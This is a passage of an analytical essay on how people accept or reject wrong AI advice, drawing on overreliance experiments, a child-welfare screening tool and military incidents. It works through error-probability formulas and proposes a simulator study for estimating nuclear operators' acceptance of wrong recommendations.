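A different kind of evidence comes from an accident in real work. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

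The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong data, often zeros for families who had a history with public services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken up to the end of 2017. Most of the errors were small.

The workers chose to investigate 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were somewhat more likely to overrule the tool when it was wrong, even though overruling it took extra effort. Effort often discourages people from correcting an AI. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes if doing so took more work.

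The 57% likely overstates overreliance, because some of those investigations were probably justified. The recalculated score is a better estimate of the risk, but it is still an estimate, and a family just below the threshold may need a visit. We also don't know how many of these cases the workers would have investigated without the tool, because the researchers couldn't reproduce the fault for earlier calls.

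The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These decisions were well founded, since more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others. When the score was too high, the workers showed clear signs of discounting it only in the highest range. They may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, or a long family history may be easier to notice than the lack of one.

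De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they heard the call, could look up the family's records, where the information was still correct, and had learned to read those records by making these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start after such a tool arrives may not learn to do this. An operator whose AI and instruments share a faulty sensor would have no correct record to consult.

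### Knowledge, experience and accountability

The studies with details on all these points show how little the word "trained" has in common from one to the next.

| Participants | Knowledge of the task | Experience with the aid | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors (Chen and colleagues) | Trained, but no better than lay participants without AI | Only during the experiment | None |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Much better than the public in practice rounds | Only a description of how well tested it was | None |
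| Security professionals (Logg et al.) | Made forecasts at work somewhat more often | None | Raffle entries for accuracy |
| Australian officer cadets (Dobos and colleagues) | Familiar with shooting scenarios | Only during the experiment, with a warning about errors | None |
| Call screeners (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Had done the job without the tool | Up to 17 months | Real cases, with a supervisor's approval for some overrides |

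Only the call screeners combined knowledge, experience and accountability, and no lay group did the same work, so these studies cannot establish which of the three protects people from wrong advice. A better experiment would keep the same trained people and vary how long they had used the aid, or whether they had to justify their decisions afterwards.

Accountability probably reduces overreliance, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced automation bias. Experience with an aid could reduce overreliance or increase it. People who have seen an aid fail may learn when to doubt it, but operators who have used a very reliable one for years may never have had to reject its advice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

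In 2003, trained US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, with fatal consequences. The crews had the final decision on whether to fire, but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community.

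Rejecting a correct system can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down. Neither case can be used to calculate a rate, because investigators examine decisions that end in disaster, and nobody counts the times a crew overruled a wrong signal.

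## From a laboratory rate to an operator's error probability

Accident reports don't supply a rate, so a risk analyst has to build one from smaller probabilities. Suppose an AI adviser recommends which valve to close after an alarm. The analyst needs the chance that the operator on duty accepts a wrong recommendation and that nobody corrects the mistake before it does harm:

P(harmful error) = P(AI wrong) × P(accepted, given wrong) × P(not corrected, given accepted)

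Overreliance experiments help estimate only the chance that an operator follows the AI's advice when it is wrong. They don't measure how often the AI is wrong, because the researchers set its error rate in advance. Software tests can indicate that rate. The experiments also don't measure the chance that nobody corrects the mistake, because the trial ends when the participant answers. That chance depends on the crew, the procedures, the instruments and how fast the plant reacts.

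The formula covers one route to an accident. Operators can also cause one by rejecting correct advice, and that risk needs its own calculation. An analyst estimating the risk the AI adds, rather than the total risk, should use excess error, because some operators would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### A worked example

All the inputs here are invented. Operators consult the AI 100 times a year, it is wrong 2% of the time, and the crew fails to correct 5% of the wrong recommendations that an operator accepts.

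| | Low acceptance | High acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accepted, given wrong | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Not corrected, given accepted | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful errors per consultation | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Harmful errors per year | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average time between them | 100 years | 12.5 years |

Published laboratory rates cover most of the range from 10% to 80%, so an analyst's choice of paper could change the estimated error probability nearly eightfold. But the other two terms, the AI's error rate and the share of its errors that a colleague misses, can matter more. If the AI is wrong on 20% of consultations during unusual events, and the colleague misses half the errors because they check the advice by asking the same AI, the estimate for those events is a hundred times higher at the same acceptance rate.

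Risk analysts call the second of these problems dependency, meaning that one person's failure makes the next person's more likely. For example, a second operator who has read the same persuasive explanation from the AI is a poor independent check on the first. Under guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts start by assessing whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, describe dependency as a critical source of uncertainty, particularly when operators must take several actions in sequence under growing stress.

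The formula also shows that a low acceptance rate may not be enough to meet a strict failure target. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, contrasts AI engineers' talk of 94% correct answers with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. If an AI is wrong 6% of the time and operators accept half of its errors, the crew could miss only about one in 30,000 of those accepted errors to reach one in a million. If operators accept just 5% of the errors, the crew could still miss only about one in 3,000.

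### How the laboratory differs from the control room

The table gives the likely direction of error if an analyst uses a laboratory rate for the middle term.

| Typical experiment | Control room | Laboratory rate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers plant the errors | Errors fall on cases the AI finds hard | Too low if planted errors are easier to spot, otherwise unknown |
| Wrong advice on a fifth or a quarter of trials | Wrong advice is rare | Too low |
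| Participants must choose an answer | Operators can investigate first | Too high |
| One session | Years of use | Unknown, but too low if the AI is very reliable |
| A small bonus or none | Accountability for the outcome | Too high |
| One person | A crew with procedures | Too high for the crew as a whole |

Planted errors can give a misleading acceptance rate even if the experimenter gets the AI's overall accuracy right. Suppose 90% of consultations are routine. The AI is wrong on 1% of these, and operators accept 10% of those errors. The other 10% of consultations are hard. The AI is wrong on 11% of these, and operators accept 80% of those errors. Overall, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, as in the worked example. More than half of its errors fall on hard cases, so operators accept about 49% of them. An experimenter who spread wrong advice evenly across cases would measure an acceptance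 rate of 17%. Using a real model's own mistakes avoids this problem if the cases resemble the plant's. Experimenters can also raise the rate by scripting the mistake that people are tempted to make, as Shaw and Nave did.

The rarity of real errors probably makes operators more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. In the worked example, operators get about two wrong recommendations a year, while participants in the meal experiment got three in 12 scored questions. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on using AI to review nuclear safety documents, warns that an aid with 95% accuracy may cause its worst failures after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Jones and colleagues' experiments support this, since people who got feedback were easier to persuade if their adviser had always been right.

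The option to investigate should lower acceptance if the operator has time and a source of information that doesn't share the AI's fault. It won't help operators who see no reason to use it. In the film experiments, people could say "I don't know" without penalty, but almost nobody did once an AI had given an answer.

Years of use could raise or lower acceptance. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues tested novices on a nuclear control-room simulator and found that they trusted a fairly reliable automated aid only moderately. The researchers caution that one session can't show how trust develops, and that complacency may grow with familiarity. Stein adds that staff who leave routine checks to an AI may lose the skill they need to notice its errors.

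Accountability probably lowers acceptance. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer commission and omission errors, while a requirement to follow procedures didn't have the same effect. But the effect of accountability depends on what people expect to answer for. If managers question every decision to overrule the AI and none to follow it, accountability could raise acceptance.

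A crew has more chances than one person to catch a mistake. An analyst who lowers the acceptance rate to account for this, then multiplies by the probability of no correction, counts the crew's effect twice. Crews may also help less than expected. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

Lack of training is another difference, and comparing tutors with lay participants suggests that it makes laboratory rates too high. Nobody has measured all these biases in one setting, so an analyst has no grounds for assuming they cancel out.

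### When the AI gives no warning

The chain so far covers only commission errors, the kind most of these experiments measure. Omission errors need a different chain, made up of the chances that something goes wrong in the plant, that the AI fails to report it, that the operator doesn't notice, and that nobody else does either.

Omission is a substantial category of error in nuclear work. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, reproduce a list of 22 types of control-room task, from checking an alarm to diagnosing a fault, and operators can fail at every one by omitting it. Omission in this sense includes failing to act because an aid was silent, but it also covers tasks left out for other reasons.

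In an experiment by Watkins and colleagues, 31 novices worked through an emergency procedure with an automated aid while also watching 12 gauges that the aid didn't cover. They had to tap any gauge that fell below 20%, but they caught only about 58% of the drops, even though they rated their workload as very low. The experiment shows that a person can do well on the steps an aid covers and still do badly on what it leaves out. It had no group without the aid, so it can't show whether automation made participants less watchful.

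### Sampling error and differences between tasks

Suppose that 100 people each get three pieces of wrong advice, and that they accept half of it overall. The 300 answers carry less information than 300 answers from different people would, because some participants accept almost everything and others almost nothing. Statisticians measure this with a within-person correlation. It is zero if a person's answer on one trial tells us nothing about their answers on the others, and one if each person always responds in the same way. The number of effective observations is

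total answers ÷ [1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 1.6, or about 188. The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±7 percentage points, compared with ±6 for 300 independent answers.

Adding trials per person is an inefficient way to increase the effective number of observations. Giving each person 30 pieces of wrong advice instead of three would produce 3,000 answers but only about 309 effective observations. Doubling the number of people, with three pieces each, would produce 375.

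The formula leaves out a second kind of clustering. If everyone gets the same three pieces of wrong advice, the experiment has sampled many people but only three errors. One of these may be unusually easy to spot, and recruiting more people won't correct for that.

Differences between tasks are larger still. With one AI, the rates of harmful switches in *More Isn't Always Better* ran from 27% to 51% across three tasks with the same interface and AI accuracy. The three rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points, although some of that is sampling error. If a fourth task came from the same family, a rough 95% range for its rate would extend 25 points either side of the family's average, even if we knew that average exactly and tested 100 people on the new task. Testing unlimited participants would only narrow the range to about 24 points either side.

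A larger experiment on an old task therefore does little to help an analyst predict the rate for a new one. It narrows the confidence interval, but that interval describes only how precisely the researchers measured their own task. A control room also differs more from each of these three tasks than they differ from one another, so 25 points is optimistic.

### What human reliability researchers have measured

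Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk analysis that estimates human error probabilities. One current method, the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA, divides an operator's action into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The analyst considers how each could fail and which factors, such as stress or poor displays, make failure more likely. Someone who accepts wrong advice may have missed a reading, misunderstood the plant's condition or judged the options badly. An overreliance rate counts all of these errors together, so an analyst can't easily assign it to one function.

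Bye argues that analysts can still use most modern methods for AI advice, because these methods start from what the person has to do rather than from the technology. That may be right, but the methods still need numbers. Recent work supplies related ones:

- Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, calculate error probabilities for the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in 2019 after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor. For one task, high stress and degraded attention raise the probability of an incorrect action from 0.00029 to 0.0008. The starting values and multipliers come from earlier research, and the paper leaves the probability of AI errors to future work.
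- Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants. The odds that staff had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when the event involved an interface problem. Nobody counted the occasions when staff used the same interfaces without trouble, so these events can't give an error probability.
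- Sezer and Akyuz, in *Probabilistic modelling for human–machine interface (HMI) failures in automation*, model failures on ships' bridges that have digital decision support. They rely on expert judgement.

None of these gives a measured probability that an operator accepts wrong AI advice. The experiment by Watkins and colleagues seems to come closer to measuring one. Its automated aid assessed each of 45 steps in a simulated response to a total loss of AC power, getting six wrong, and participants had to approve or reject each assessment. Reported "automation dependence" ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the type of step.

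For two types of step, checking equipment and changing the plant's power, the formula adds the wrong assessments that people rejected to the correct ones that they approved. The result is their accuracy, not the rate at which they accepted wrong advice.

We can still work out a ceiling on how often participants accepted wrong advice. They got 94.4% of the 17 checking steps right, which leaves an average of 0.95 mistakes per run. Two of those steps came with wrong advice. If every mistake came from accepting it, participants accepted 47% of the wrong advice, so the true rate is at most that. The same calculation for the 20 power changes gives at most 27%. Wrong advice on those was easy to recognise, because participants only had to notice that the suggested rate of change was above 50 megawatts per minute. The participants were novices, so these ceilings don't apply to licensed operators.

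### Three ways to use a laboratory rate

An analyst without operator data might use a laboratory rate as a screening value, an upper bound or a measure of how much a design change helps.

Analysts use a screening value, a deliberately pessimistic number, to decide whether a risk deserves closer study. The analyst can set one without an experiment by assuming that operators accept all wrong advice. In the worked example, that gives 0.02 × 1 × 0.05, or one harmful error per 1,000 consultations. If the plant can tolerate that rate, the analyst can stop there. If the limit is one in 10,000, the plant meets it only when operators accept no more than 10% of wrong advice.

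Few published laboratory rates are as low as 10%, and even trained people may not do that well. Stein reports that in 6% to 11% of cases in studies of decision aids, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice. If those cases include ones where the aid was right, the rate for wrong advice alone is higher. An analyst who wants to assume 10% therefore needs evidence from the plant's own operators.

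Operators could have a higher overreliance rate than crowdworkers in a laboratory, even though they know more and have more to lose, because real errors are rare and concentrated on hard cases, and because operators may have had years of good experience with the AI. The laboratory rate is therefore not a safe upper bound. The only safe one is 100%, and using it in place of a rate of 50% only doubles the final estimate.

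The case for using relative effects is stronger. If low stakes raise acceptance under both an old and a new screen design, comparing the two designs may remove much of the bias. Analysts already use multipliers to adjust error probabilities, as Jafarli and Al-Douri do for stress.

A laboratory effect can be expressed in several ways, and each gives a different estimate for operators. In the meal experiment, making people think first cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, which is a fall of 16 percentage points, a quarter of the rate, or nearly half the odds. If operators accept 10% of wrong advice with the old design, subtracting 16 points would give a negative probability. A fall of a quarter would bring them to 7.5%, and the same change in odds would bring them to about 5.5%. We can't tell from the experiment which of these two estimates is right. The effect may also vanish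 on another task, as it did when people chose an exercise, answering first and then reading why the AI disagreed. A design change that has helped on several tasks is a good candidate for a test with operators, but a multiplier from one experiment shouldn't go straight into a safety case.

Critics could object that a rate measured in crowdworkers is worse than no rate, because it could be mistaken for a measurement of operators. The objection is strong if an analyst copies a single rate into the formula, but weaker if the alternative is an expert's guess, since laboratory results can at least stop experts from assuming that people nearly always catch an AI's mistakes.

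Nuclear researchers already use inexperienced participants more carefully. Park and colleagues describe a US programme called SHEEP, in which students operate simplified plant simulators after brief training. Its data supplement those from licensed operators on full-scale simulators. The researchers compare the two groups' error probabilities on the same types of task to check how far the students' results apply to licensed operators. Research on AI advice has no such comparison for control rooms.

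### A study that would supply the missing number

IFE (2022), a research institute in Norway, describes a laboratory, HAMMLAB, with three full-scale nuclear plant simulators, where professional crews work while researchers control the scenario and watch from a gallery. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a smaller laboratory nearby where researchers test operators individually on automation failures.

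Researchers could also collect data during routine training. A Korean project called HuREX gathered 165 training records from digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019, covering 20 scenarios with five to 12 runs each. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used data from this project and a similar American one to estimate human error probabilities.

A study of AI advice could have licensed crews use the adviser for several months of ordinary training, during which it would be as reliable as the real product. Meanwhile, researchers would test the software on thousands of simulated events and collect the mistakes it made. Each crew would later encounter two of these mistakes in separate sessions, among many correct recommendations and with no hint that anything was different. Operators could check instruments, phone colleagues in the plant, follow their procedures or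 wait.

The researchers would record whether the operator began to act on the wrong advice, whether that person or a colleague reversed the action, and whether they did so before a deadline set by the plant's physics. This would measure acceptance and correction on the same events, so the analyst wouldn't have to assume they are independent. Some crews would face the same events without the AI, to measure how much error the wrong advice adds. Others would receive correct advice, to measure how often operators reject it. Some sessions should include a fault that the AI fails to report, to measure omission errors.

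Asking operators what they would do is no substitute for observing what they do. Stein describes pilots who said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator.

With 40 crews and two wrong recommendations each, researchers would have 80 observations, or about 62 effective ones if the correlation within crews were 0.3. If operators accepted 20% of the wrong advice, the margin of error would be about 10 points, which is small enough to tell an acceptance rate of 10% from one of 80%. But the sample would be too small to establish how often crews fail to correct a mistake. Operators would have accepted about 16 wrong recommendations, and even if crews corrected all of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%. To estimate that rate, the analyst would have to combine these results with records of how crews catch other kinds of error.

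To test whether cheap experiments can predict operators' behaviour, researchers would give simplified versions of the same events to students and online participants. If the types of event that misled these lay participants most also misled operators most, later laboratory results would be far more useful. With eight types of event, each would have only about ten observations from crews, so the study could detect only large differences between types.

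Crews can take part without suspicion only once, since people who discover planted errors will look for more. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", making use of this suspicion by having a language model give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. In training, this might teach operators to check, and it would steadily produce data on wrong advice. But the operators would know that errors were coming, so they would probably accept advice less often than operators who had learned to expect none.
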